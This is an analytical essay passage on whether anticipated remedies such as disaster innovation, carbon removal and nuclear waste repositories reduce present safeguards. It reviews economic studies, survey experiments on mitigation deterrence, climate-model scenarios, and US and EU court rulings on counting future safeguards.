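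In the working paper, an extra 1,000 earthquake deaths raises a country's patents for earthquake-proof buildings and earthquake detection by 1.3 to 1.5 percent in the same year. For buildings, the effects over that year and the next five add up to 19 to 24 percent of one year's patents, or about ten extra patents in a country that usually files 50 a year. The six-year total is 88 percent for 1,000 flood deaths, and about 20 percent for drought-resistant crops after a drought that costs $1 billion.

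Disasters abroad had much smaller effects, and Miao and Popp found no sign that foreign earthquakes led to more patents for safer buildings. They left out countries with fewer than five patents in a field, so most of the countries in their sample are rich. Many of the countries with the most frequent droughts, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia, had no patents for drought-resistant crops.

Later work has found similar responses elsewhere. *Disaster-mitigating and general innovative responses to climate disasters* (Hu, Lei and colleagues, 2018) reports that past climate disasters led to more protective patents in Chinese provinces between 2005 and 2013. Research published in 2025 by Xianling Long and Zhiqiang Wang, summarized in VoxChina's *From Heat to High-Tech*, found that exposure to heat since 2003 had raised the number of patents for coping with climate change by about 9 percent and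 for cutting emissions by about 11 percent. The number of patents unrelated to the climate didn't change significantly.

Some inventors seem to respond to more than market incentives. In *Inventors' Personal Experience of Natural Disasters and Green Innovation*, Keding and Ritterrath (2025) matched French and German inventors to disaster records and found that inventors personally affected by a disaster later produced 8.2 percent more green patents. Most of the increase was in technologies that reduce emissions, which mainly benefit other people.

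None of these results shows that the inventions saved anyone. Miao and Popp say they have little to report about whether the new technologies made later disasters less harmful.

### Heat and American crops

Moscona and Sastry's *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?* (2022; journal version 2023) is the most ambitious attempt to measure all three steps. They calculated how much extreme heat each American crop was exposed to since the mid-twentieth century, based on where farmers grew it and how much heat it could tolerate. They then counted new varieties on a government list of seeds for sale.

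Breeders shifted their work towards the crops that heat was damaging. For the average crop, rising heat led to about 20 percent more new varieties. Private companies responded more strongly than public researchers. Crop patents that mentioned heat or drought increased, while other crop patents did not.

To find out whether this helped farmers, Moscona and Sastry compared counties. Breeders respond to the heat a crop is exposed to nationwide, so a county should have more new varieties to choose from if its crops face heat elsewhere. An extra unit of extreme heat lowered the value of farmland by 0.015 percent in a county at the 25th percentile of exposure to such innovation, 0.010 percent at the median, and 0.003 percent at the 75th percentile.

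From this they estimated that innovation had prevented 19.9 percent of the damage that heat would have done to land values since 1960, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15.3 to 24.5 percent. They expect the share to fall as the climate warms. The table gives their estimates under a mid-range forecast for greenhouse gases, and the remaining damage those estimates imply.

| Period | Share of damage prevented | Damage prevented, as a share of land value | Damage remaining, as a share of land value |
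|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1960 | 19.9% | 1.7% | About 7% |
| By 2050 | 15.1% | 1.9% | About 11% |
| By 2100 | 13.0% | 2.8% | About 19% |

On these figures, harm leads to remedies, which prevent more damage over time. But the harm grows faster, so farmers still end up worse off. Moscona told the Harvard Gazette, in *Can tech save us from worst of climate change effects?* (2022), that existing data don't support the idea that technology will fully offset the economic damage, even in a country as rich as the United States.

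Even one-fifth may be too high. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Problems with Poor Proxies*, reanalysed the data and objected that the study measures a county's exposure to innovation by the heat in other counties, which closely tracks the county's own heat. Extra heat does less damage where land is already too hot for its crops, because there is less left to lose. Hot counties would therefore seem to cope better with extra heat even if nobody had invented anything.

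Fitzgerald then measured innovation directly, using the new varieties and patents in the same data. The protective effect shrank by at least 99.8 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Moscona and Sastry answered in *Response to Fitzgerald (2024)*. A later version of Fitzgerald's critique puts the reduction at 99.2 percent or more, with the same conclusion.

The criticism applies mainly to the benefit to farmers and less to the finding that breeders changed what they worked on. Fitzgerald's direct measures also have a weakness, because counting new varieties gives a better-tasting tomato the same weight as one that survives a heatwave. The effect of innovation could therefore be larger than Fitzgerald found, but the dispute makes one-fifth an unreliable figure.

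Moscona (2025), in *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention*, applied a similar method to the Dust Bowl, the drought and dust storms that stripped soil from the American Plains in the 1930s. Breeders began producing more new varieties of the crops that suffered more erosion, though these crops had shown no earlier difference in trend. The increase was 18 percent for the crop with median exposure, and it lasted long after the storms ended. The counties best placed to use the new varieties had almost no long-run fall in land values. However, Moscona again judged a county's access to innovation by the damage to the same crops in other counties, so Fitzgerald's objection may apply here too.

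People can also reduce a harm by adopting something that already exists. Xiao (2026) found that firms exposed to heat invested more in machinery and automation, which reduced their productivity losses on hot days. The effect was concentrated among firms that had no trouble raising money and faced large long-run rises in temperature.

### Pollution and income

Other studies leave out invention and measure whether pollution falls as countries become richer. The best known is *Economic Growth and the Environment*, published in 1995 by the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger. They compared measurements of city air and river water from many countries and found that most kinds of pollution first rose with income and then fell. The turning point usually came before income reached $8,000 a person in 1985 dollars, or roughly $24,000 today. Economists call this pattern the *environmental Kuznets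 curve*, and it inspired the theoretical curve for existential risk.

Grossman and Krueger believed that air became cleaner as incomes rose mainly because richer citizens demanded stricter rules. The curve is therefore poor evidence that growth will clean up pollution without regulation.

The economist David Stern doubts that most countries follow such a curve. *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004) criticized the statistics behind it. Income and pollution both drift over time, and two drifting quantities can seem related when they aren't. The results also depend on which countries are included. In 2001, Stern and Michael Common had estimated that sulphur emissions in rich countries peaked at an income of around $9,000 a person. When they included poorer countries, the estimate rose above $100,000, far more than the average income in any country at the time.

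Stern's alternative is that growth tends to increase pollution at every level of income, while better technology and stricter rules reduce it over time. Suppose each 1 percent of growth adds 0.8 percent to emissions, and cleaner methods cut them by 2 percent a year. A rich country growing by 2 percent a year will see emissions fall by 0.4 percent, while a poorer country growing by 6 percent will see them rise by 2.8 percent. The rich country's air improves partly because its economy is growing slowly. Faster growth helps only if it also speeds up the cuts from cleaner methods enough to outweigh the emissions it adds. The same condition applies to safeguards in the growth models.

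The pattern is weakest for carbon dioxide. A city that cuts its smoke gets most of the benefit itself, and soon, but a country that cuts its carbon dioxide emissions shares the benefit with the whole world and later generations. In 1995 Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Thomas Selden estimated that carbon dioxide emissions would peak only when income reached about $35,000 a person in 1986 dollars, more than almost any country earned at the time. Several rich countries have since cut their emissions considerably, but world emissions were still rising in 2025.

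Income seems to protect people from natural disasters too, though not by itself. Miao and Popp cite a 2005 study in which Matthew Kahn found that richer and more democratic countries suffered fewer deaths from disasters. Kahn attributed this to better infrastructure, regulation and emergency services.

### What inventors respond to

There is good evidence that people invent things to avoid their own losses, provided that they can pay. During the Dust Bowl, farmers whose crops were failing wanted hardier seed, and companies made large profits by selling it to them. But inventors respond more to potential profit than to harm. Moscona (2023) counted the world's patents for fighting crop pests that live in only one country and found 42.1 per pest for the United States, 1.9 for India and 1.0 for Brazil. Moscona and Sastry found that American breeders responded more to heat that damaged widely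 planted American crops, and essentially not at all to heat in other countries.

There is also strong evidence that inventors respond to prices, and a tax can extend this effect to harms that would otherwise cost the buyer nothing. A carmaker has the same reason to respond to expensive petrol whether a shortage or a tax raised the price, but only a tax can be set according to the harm done to people who breathe the fumes.

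The effect of laws is harder to isolate, because laws often change at the same time as prices and public opinion. Miao and Popp suspect that earthquakes lead to safer buildings for years afterwards partly because governments revise building codes. In a 2003 article on the US Clean Air Act of 1990, Popp showed that the form of a law also matters. Before 1990, new coal-fired power stations had to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke, and inventors mostly made them cheaper to run. The 1990 law let power companies trade permits to pollute, so removing more sulphur saved them money, and inventors began to make scrubbers that removed more.

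These studies give little reason to expect much invention when a harm falls on people who aren't customers and no law or tax covers it. The inventors Keding and Ritterrath studied are a partial exception, but they had suffered from a disaster themselves.

### Harms that happen rarely or only once

All of these studies rely on harms that happened repeatedly or grew gradually, in many places, and left people able to respond. A flood with a one in ten chance of happening each year is almost certain to happen at least once in 50 years, and researchers can see what people invent afterwards. A catastrophe with a one in a thousand chance each year has a 95 percent chance of not happening in that time, so there would probably be no loss to prompt inventions, even if the catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as the flood.

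The statistical studies found little sign that people act on forecasts, although governments did so when they restricted CFCs in spray cans. Moscona and Sastry found that crop breeders responded within a decade of a rise in heat, and sometimes later, but found no evidence that they responded in advance. Miao and Popp concluded that private inventors are unlikely to produce much protection against climate damage until people have experienced it, and suggested that public research funding might bring some of that protection forward. The weak response to foreign disasters is also discouraging, because it means people learn less from disasters that happen to others.

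It would also be a mistake to extrapolate from the size of the response to much larger disasters. Even if 1,000 earthquake deaths lead to extra patents equal to about a fifth of a year's work, a million deaths would not necessarily lead to 200 years' work, because the number of engineers is limited and some of them would be killed.

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best recent example of a fast response to a rare disaster. Clancy notes in *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* that scientists produced effective vaccines in record time and that the share of American patent applications related to remote work jumped. Governments had agreed to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, so companies didn't have to wait for customers. Researchers had also been studying related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. Even so, about 1.8 million people had died of confirmed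 infections by the end of 2020, when the first vaccination campaigns were just beginning.

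## Experiments and climate planning: what a promised fix does to present effort

Inventors mostly respond to harm that has already happened, but people who expect a remedy may do less in the meantime. Climate researchers, who have studied this possibility the most, call it *moral hazard* or *mitigation deterrence*, where "mitigation" means only cutting greenhouse-gas emissions.

The research concerns two promised fixes. *Carbon removal* takes carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by growing forests or filtering the air with machines. *Solar geoengineering* would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere, but would not remove the carbon dioxide.

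### What people do after hearing about a fix

*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2016) analysed the choices of 658 Germans in an online experiment. Each person received €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets, at €1 per 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Everyone first read about climate change. One group also read about the benefits and risks of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Another read more about climate change instead, so the researchers could check whether a longer text alone changed what people bought.

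People who read only the basic text bought 4.00 offsets on average, those who read more about climate change bought 4.22, and those who read about spraying bought 4.59. None of these differences was statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for education, attitudes and other factors, reading about spraying raised purchases by 0.77 offsets, or about 39 kilograms, which was statistically significant. But they measured some of those attitudes after people had read the texts, which can bias the adjustment. The unadjusted averages are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.1 offsets to a rise of 1.3, so the experiment is better evidence against a large drop in effort than for an increase.

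A year later, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues reported a less reassuring result from a survey of 984 American adults. Some read about carbon removal in general or one method of it, while a control group did not. Everyone then rated policies for cutting emissions. People who read about removal in general, or about machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, saw climate change as less of a threat, and people who saw less of a threat supported the policies less. The same happened with *bioenergy with carbon capture and storage*, in which a power station burns plants and stores the carbon dioxide underground. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about replanting forests did not have this effect, and it raised conservatives' support. The University of Chicago, where one of the researchers worked, announced that knowing about carbon removal could put emission cuts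 at risk.

However, the researchers found an *indirect effect*, which doesn't necessarily mean that support fell overall. Suppose reading about removal lowers a person's sense of threat by 0.2 points, and each lost point goes with 0.5 points less support. The indirect effect is then −0.1 points. If the same text raises support by 0.1 points for some other reason, support doesn't change. In some groups, a positive direct effect did offset part of the loss.

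The German and American results can both be right. Spraying acid into the sky sounds alarming, and 42 percent of the Germans who read about it said they had become more worried about climate change, while only 3 percent said they had become less worried. The Americans read about removing carbon, which sounds more like cleaning up. The German study also measured whether people gave up money, while the American study measured their opinions.

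Later experiments have mostly found small effects or none. Campbell-Arvai's team ran two more experiments on carbon removal, with mixed results, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tested appeals for climate action on about 340,000 Facebook users. Mentioning solar geoengineering made little difference to engagement unless the message was extreme.

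*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions* (2025) describes a survey of 2,509 Americans with a preregistered analysis. Participants read about solar geoengineering, cutting emissions, both or neither, then rated eight climate policies. Reading about both raised average support by 0.053 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, but this difference could have been chance. Reading about geoengineering also made people less confident that technology could solve the problem without large cuts in emissions.

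The effect of a promised fix depends a lot on how people hear about it. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement* (2024), a review of research on solar geoengineering, describes an experiment in which people read a very negative, a neutral or a very positive text. Support for cutting emissions fell only among those who read the very positive one, which called geoengineering a "great solution" that left little more to do. The review concludes that, on average, learning about geoengineering doesn't reduce people's support for emission cuts.

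Stated preferences can show whether information changes what people think, and any loss of effort has to start there. They are weaker evidence of what people would do, because respondents pay nothing when they tick "support" for a carbon tax. Offset purchases are better evidence of behaviour, although the German participants were spending the researchers' money. All of these experiments tested a short text, whereas an industry can promote a promised fix for decades.

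The people in the experiments also don't decide climate policy. In an online discussion of the 2025 survey, Olaf Corry objected to its conclusion that worries about moral hazard shouldn't discourage research. He argued that this conclusion assumes public opinion decides whether governments cut emissions. A finance minister or an oil company might respond to a promised fix very differently from a survey panel.

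### How future removal entered climate plans

Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, reviewed the dispute and found that people who disagree about the risk of delay often define it differently. The effect is easiest to see in the scenarios that inform climate policy, because researchers can compare plans with and without removal.

These scenarios come from *integrated assessment models*, computer models that combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Researchers typically set a limit on warming and have the model find the cheapest way to stay within it. The limit implies a *carbon budget*, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit. In this budget, a tonne removed in 2070 offsets a tonne emitted today.

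The models also give less weight to later costs. Suppose removing a tonne will cost $300 in 50 years, while avoiding a tonne costs $50 now. If the model discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a common choice, the $300 counts as about $26, so the cheapest plan is to emit now and remove later. At 1 percent it counts as about $182, and the cheapest plan is to cut now. Most models also assume the removal is certain to work.

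Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, examined 76 scenarios with at least a 66 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The remaining carbon budgets mostly ranged from 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes, or 15 to 30 years of emissions at the then-current rate. Many scenarios also assumed the removal of about as much carbon as the whole budget, which roughly doubled how much could be emitted. Most of the removal came from bioenergy with carbon capture, which typically required land one to two times the size of India and had only one large demonstration plant. Modellers usually published emissions after subtracting removal, so many policymakers didn't realize how much removal the plans required.

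Anderson and Peters called this reliance on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If removal works as planned, slower cuts now would probably cause only a small, temporary overshoot of the temperature goals. If it fails, the world could be heading for something like 4°C of warming, and poor communities that had emitted little would suffer most. Shue's objection to such bets is similar. Anderson and Peters would still fund research into removal, but would plan emission cuts on the assumption that it won't work at scale.

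The physicist Klaus Lackner and others replied to Anderson and Peters in a letter reprinted in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). They said the pair had no evidence that faith in carbon removal had delayed anything, because countries had an obvious reason to do too little anyway, since each hoped the others would do the work. They compared removal to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even if it may not save them. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal was more like letting someone jump into a torrent and promising to rescue them with a technology nobody had developed. As evidence of delay, they cited scenarios without removal, which require much faster emissions cuts.

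That evidence shows only what a consistent planner would do. Governments' actual pledges for the Paris Agreement of 2015 implied that emissions would rise until at least 2030, which fell short of what even most plans that included carbon removal required. The promise of removal can't have been the only reason for the delay, though it may have made the pledges look closer to the goal than they were.

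### Thirty years of promised technologies

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson (2020) argue that carbon removal is the latest in a series of such promises. They divide climate policy since about 1990 into five periods, each with its own way of stating the goal and its own favoured technologies.

| Period | How governments and researchers stated the goal | Technologies promised | What had happened by 2020 |
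|---|---|---|---|
| Around Rio, 1992 | Stabilize greenhouse gases | Energy efficiency, forests, new nuclear power | Britain completed one more nuclear plant, and land use worldwide was still releasing carbon |
| Around Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Efficiency, switching from coal to gas, carbon capture at power stations | Efficiency and gas spread, but less than promised, and carbon capture hardly got beyond research |
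| Around Copenhagen, 2009 | Limit the concentration in the air | Carbon capture on a large scale, with bioenergy to follow | Very little capture |
| Around Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | Stay within a carbon budget | Bioenergy with carbon capture | Very little removal |
| Since Paris, 2015 | Limit the rise in temperature | More removal, including machines that filter the air | Unproven at scale |

Each technology began as a way to meet the goal more cheaply, but as emissions kept rising, the plans came to depend on it. Companies also kept building fossil-fuel power stations, partly because they could describe them as ready for carbon capture, though most never got it. McLaren and Markusson accept that many of the scientists and modellers who promised these technologies did so in good faith.

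Nobody can check whether governments would have cut emissions faster without the promises. The history also takes most of its national examples from Britain. It gives little space to wind turbines and solar panels, which became much cheaper in the same decades, and covering them more fully would make technological promises look more reliable.

### The cost of a fix that doesn't arrive

Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021) used one of these models in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* to find out what happens when planners count on removal and it fails. To limit warming to about 1.75°C, they write in Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021), the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 30 percent during the 2020s if removal were certain to be available later, and by about 70 percent if it weren't.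 The effort would cost an average of about 1 percent of world GDP over the century with removal and 3 percent without it.

When carbon removal was uncertain, cuts for the 2020s had to be set before it was known whether removal would work. With a 20 percent chance of failure, the best plan lowered emissions to about 12 billion tonnes in 2030, almost the same as if removal were impossible. When removal was certain, the figure was about 29 billion.

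The expected-mitigation standard would normally give a good deal of credit to a fix with an 80 percent chance of arriving, but here it gives almost none for the 2020s. The researchers allowed no breach of the limit, and if removal failed, no later effort could make up for a decade of slow cuts. In reality, people can miss a temperature target by a little, so the strict limit exaggerates the caution needed for a small chance of failure. With a limit of 2°C, which leaves more room to recover, a 20 percent chance of failure could require as little as 3 billion tonnes of extra cuts in 2030 instead of 17 billion.

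In another scenario, planners in every decade of the century expect greenhouse gas removal to arrive within ten years, and it never does. They exceed the carbon budget by more than 400 billion tonnes and the temperature limit by about 0.3°C. *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren 2020) deliberately examines plausible worst cases, because nobody can go back and make the emissions cuts that a promise of removal replaced. Estimates of this kind go up to about 1.5°C of extra warming.

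Planning without carbon removal is also expensive. In Grant and colleagues' model, costs peak at 5 to 6 percent of GDP in the mid-2030s, and the burden could fall heavily on poorer households. But if planners prepare for removal to fail and it works, they can either ease their emissions cuts or keep cutting and use removal as an extra. The second choice takes another 825 billion tonnes out of the air and brings warming back to about 1.2°C by 2100, and it costs 20 percent more than never using removal.

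World emissions were still rising in 2025, so the cautious plan for the 2020s is no longer available. By the logic of this model, the 1.75°C limit now depends on carbon removal.

### Removal promised and removal achieved

Removing the 825 billion tonnes from 2031 to 2100 would require an average of nearly 12 billion tonnes a year. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, an international assessment whose second edition appeared in 2024, estimated that people were removing about 2 billion tonnes a year, almost all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods, including bioenergy with carbon capture and machines that filter the air, removed about 1.3 million tonnes a year, which is as much carbon dioxide as the world emits in about 17 minutes.

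New technologies often start small, so a low figure in 2024 doesn't prove that carbon removal will fail. But many of the scenarios Anderson and Peters examined had bioenergy with carbon capture operating on a large scale by 2030, now only four years away.

### The case for relying on removal

Even critics of these plans accept that some targets require removal. Anderson says in the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction* that without removal, limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean ending all carbon emissions within a decade. Markusson and McLaren see little or no hope of reaching net-zero emissions targets without a lot of removal. This is a good reason to develop removal quickly, but it doesn't make removal more likely to work, so targets that require it may be out of reach.

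Defenders can also point to technologies that did better than forecast. In 2009 the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts of solar power worldwide by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had roughly eight times as much by the end of 2024. Battery packs became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2024, which also surprised most forecasters. Someone in 2009 who ignored future improvements would have greatly overestimated today's cost of cutting emissions.

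Solar panels and batteries, however, had two advantages over carbon removal. Factories make them in huge numbers, so manufacturers get a lot of practice, and customers want the electricity or the car. Someone who pays to bury a tonne of carbon dioxide gets nothing to use, so governments would have to pay for most removal or require companies to do it. Solar power also became cheap because governments and customers bought panels when they were still expensive. That supports spending money on removal now, but not postponing other climate work until removal is available.

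### Which lessons apply to other technologies

The experiments give little support to the earlier worry that people who are confident of a remedy will press less for it, at least among members of the public who read a balanced account. But people who sell a technology seldom describe its future fixes in balanced terms. Andreessen's description of AI as a "universal problem solver" is closer to the very positive text, the only one of the three texts that reduced support for cutting emissions.

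Other promised fixes may also be less frightening than solar geoengineering. Some of the Germans probably bought offsets because they hoped it would never be used. People promised safer cars or more reliable software would have no such reason to work harder in the meantime.

The results from climate models apply less directly to other technologies. A tonne of carbon dioxide removed later can largely cancel a tonne emitted now, so a planner can trade one for the other. With most technologies, a later fix can't cancel earlier harm, so it is an even poorer substitute for present safeguards than carbon removal is for present emissions cuts. But a fault in a single product may do no lasting damage to anyone else, and its maker can often try again if the first fix fails. In such cases, a small chance of failure doesn't call for the extreme caution of Grant and colleagues' strictest scenario.

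*Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (Ampah, Jin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments set separate requirements for cutting emissions and for removing carbon, so that a promise of removal can't excuse a failure to cut emissions. A regulator could do the same with another harmful technology, by requiring its makers to reduce the harm with the means they already have and to pay for research into better ones.

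## Courts and regulators: rulings on safeguards not yet in place

Officials who approve or refuse projects must decide whether to count safeguards that don't exist yet. Courts in the United States and Europe have ruled on cases involving reactors, a motorway, a wind farm and a ski resort, where the extent of the harm depended on such a safeguard. Under some laws, officials must not count it. Under others, they may rely on it if they also study what would happen without it, or they need only describe it to the public.

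### California's condition for new reactors

Used fuel from a nuclear reactor stays dangerously radioactive for thousands of years. The American nuclear industry expected to reprocess it, so engineers gave reactors only small pools of water to store it temporarily. Reprocessing didn't develop as planned, and by 1983 about 8,000 metric tons of used fuel had built up. Most research on permanent disposal focused on burying it deep underground, but the country had no site for it.

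In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that there was a demonstrated, federally approved method of permanently disposing of nuclear waste. Two power companies sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had considered the same problem in 1977 and kept licensing reactors, because it saw progress towards a disposal site and thought temporary storage would do until one was ready.

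The U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's law in 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. It agreed with the companies that a state may not ban reactors on safety grounds, but held that states may decide whether a power plant makes economic sense. The Court accepted California's explanation that its concern was economic. If the spent-fuel pools filled up, reactors might have to shut down, or their owners might face unpredictable costs. An NRC licence meant that a plant was safe to build, not that it was a good investment. Two justices agreed with the result but thought a state could also ban reactors for fear of a meltdown.

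The Court therefore ruled only that California was free to disregard the prospect of future disposal, not that it was right to do so. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) says that even this surprised many observers, because the Court usually deferred to the NRC.

In 1982 Congress passed a law setting a schedule for underground repositories. The Senate's version would have declared that the law itself satisfied any requirement for an approved disposal technology, although nobody had built a repository. The House removed that clause, partly to avoid affecting the California case.

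### Whether the law cost California low-carbon power

Critics of California's law can argue that it kept the state burning fossil fuels to avoid a waste problem that has so far done little harm. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. Gas plants supplying the same power would emit roughly 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

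It is less clear that the law stopped anyone from building a reactor. The trial court found that the law helped to make further nuclear investment "an unreasonable risk", and that the companies would revive their plans if the courts struck down this law and some related ones. A new plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, so a company had to spend millions of dollars before knowing whether the state would be satisfied. But the companies told the Supreme Court that they wouldn't build in California unless the courts overturned much of the state's system for approving power plants. *States in Energy Regulation* (1983), a law journal article, cites a New York Times report from six days after the ruling, headlined "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban".

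California's law probably blocked few reactors in the 1980s, if any. Utilities eventually cancelled every American reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978, including those in states without such a law, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The law was still in force in 2025, when power companies were again interested in building reactors, so it may block more of them now than it did then.

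California's fear that reactors would run out of storage space proved exaggerated. Utilities packed their pools more tightly and later moved older fuel into dry casks of steel and concrete. A law that recognizes only one remedy can block a technology even after another remedy has solved much of the problem. But California was partly right about the cost. The federal government had promised to start collecting spent fuel in 1998, and it has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to do so.

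### The NRC's confidence in a repository

The NRC, meanwhile, had to justify its optimism. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, told it to consider whether there was "reasonable assurance" that there would be somewhere to send the fuel by the time the plants' licences expired. The NRC answered in 1984 with its Waste Confidence Decision, finding that a repository would be ready by 2007–2009 and that fuel could safely stay at a plant for 30 years after the plant's licence ended. As the NRC's *Waste Confidence* explains, the agency used this general finding in its environmental reviews of new licences and renewals. Opponents of a particular plant couldn't challenge the finding in those reviews.

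In 1990 the NRC moved the expected date for a repository to 2025. In 2010 it dropped the date and said a repository would be available "when necessary". It also extended the period of safe storage at plants from 30 years to 60. The government had just abandoned its only candidate site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, after 20 years of work. The NRC argued that officials had learned from this failure and that the law still required a repository.

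Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. An agency must write a full environmental impact statement unless a shorter assessment shows that the effects won't be significant. The NRC had written only the shorter assessment.

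The D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) struck down the NRC's decision, which relied on a future repository for nuclear waste. The judges shared the challengers' "considerable skepticism" about a repository and observed that the NRC seemed to have no long-term plan "other than hoping for a geologic repository", but they didn't rule on whether one would ever open. They held that the NRC also had to study the consequences of failure, because even a reasonable assurance of success leaves a chance of failure. An agency may ignore a possible harm only if it is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero.

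Suppose the NRC was 90 percent sure of getting a repository. If failure to get one would do 1,000 units of damage, the expected damage is 100 units, which could easily be significant. If failure would do only one unit, the expected damage is 0.1 units, which the NRC could reasonably call insignificant. The NRC cannot know which case it is in until it estimates the damage from failure. This reasoning is close to the expected-mitigation standard.

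The judges also rejected the NRC's argument about leaks from storage pools. The agency had found that past leaks did little harm to health, and concluded that the same would be true of leaks over a further 30 years of storage. The judges replied that the past leaks might have been harmless because of conditions at those sites, or through "sheer luck". They also said the NRC couldn't prove that pools would be safe by pointing out that its inspectors were on duty. A similar objection applies to the argument that AI's faults will be fixed because earlier technologies' faults were.

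### What replaced the finding

For about two years, the NRC issued no final licences that depended on the rejected finding. In 2014 it adopted a new rule, supported by a full impact statement on the storage of spent fuel, which Environmental Law Reporter's *New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016) describes as "continued, and possibly indefinite". The statement considers what would happen if a repository opened within 60 years of the end of a plant's licence, a century after that, or never.

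Opponents sued again, arguing that the new study relied on unreasonable assumptions. One was that, if no repository ever opens, people will keep guarding the fuel and replace the casks every hundred years, forever. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in *State of New York v. NRC* (2016), finding that the agency had not acted arbitrarily.

The NRC had therefore studied the failure of one future safeguard, a repository, by assuming that another, the replacement of casks, would always succeed. Replacing a cask is much easier than opening a repository, so it is the safer one to count on for the next century or two. But few institutions have lasted even 1,000 years, and the fuel will be dangerous for much longer. This shows a weakness in letting officials rely on a future safeguard as long as they also study its failure. They can make the failure look tolerable by assuming that someone will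 cope with it.

As of 2026, the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel, and both dates the NRC predicted for one have passed. More than 90,000 metric tons are in storage, mostly at the plants that produced them. Finland has dug a repository in bedrock, which suggests that the main obstacle in the United States is political. The NRC has continued to license reactors. A challenge like the one in 2012 would probably be harder to win today, because in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases.

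### New meadows for old

The European Union's Habitats Directive protects a network of natural sites called Natura 2000. Before officials approve a project that might significantly affect one of these sites, they must establish beyond reasonable scientific doubt that it won't harm the site's "integrity".

In 2011 the Dutch government approved the widening of a motorway between 's-Hertogenbosch and Eindhoven. The project would dry out and acidify 6.7 hectares of protected wet meadow. The government planned to improve the water supply elsewhere on the site so that a larger and better area of meadow could develop there. It argued that the site as a whole wouldn't suffer.

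The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *T.C. Briels and Others v Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2014). It ruled that officials assessing a project may count measures that avoid or reduce damage, but not measures that make up for the damage afterwards. A noise barrier on the motorway would count because it would reduce the noise reaching the meadows. The new meadows would not count because they would do nothing to reduce the damage to the old ones. The Court added that the benefits of a new habitat are very hard to predict and take years to appear. It also feared that officials would relabel compensation as mitigation to get round the rules.

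Tanchev (2018), a legal adviser's opinion to the Court in *Grace and Sweetman*, describes two cases in which the Court applied similar reasoning to other safeguards. In Belgium, the developers of a port project would have created new habitat before destroying 20 hectares of mudflats and marshes. The Court refused to count the new habitat because it wouldn't be complete when officials assessed the project. In Germany, a power station's cooling system would kill migrating fish, and the station's owners relied on a fish ladder to help other fish reach their breeding grounds. The Court refused to count the ladder because nobody would know how well it worked until after several years of monitoring.

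### Hen harriers and a wind farm

The Irish case Tanchev was advising on was harder because the protected habitat was already changing. Two state-owned companies wanted to build 16 wind turbines in County Tipperary, inside an area of about 20,900 hectares protected for the hen harrier, a bird of prey. Harriers hunt over open bog and young conifer plantations but avoid mature forest, so the best hunting grounds move as foresters cut and replant trees.

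The turbines and roads would take up 9 hectares, and the birds were likely to avoid another 162.7 hectares nearby. In return, the companies would restore 41.2 hectares of bog and keep 137.3 hectares of forest permanently open, starting no later than the year before construction. That adds up to 178.5 hectares gained for 171.7 lost, although 14.2 hectares of the restored bog would be so close to a turbine that the birds would avoid it. Ireland's Supreme Court was satisfied that the plan would at least maintain the amount of suitable habitat and probably increase it.

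Tanchev still advised against counting the plan. He thought that the whole protected area mattered, including forest that might become suitable later, and that the turbines would make part of it unusable for as long as they stood. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Environment & Planning Group Update July 2018* (2018) reports that the Court followed his advice in July 2018. The Court ruled that officials may count a protective measure only when they are sufficiently certain that it will help avoid the harm.

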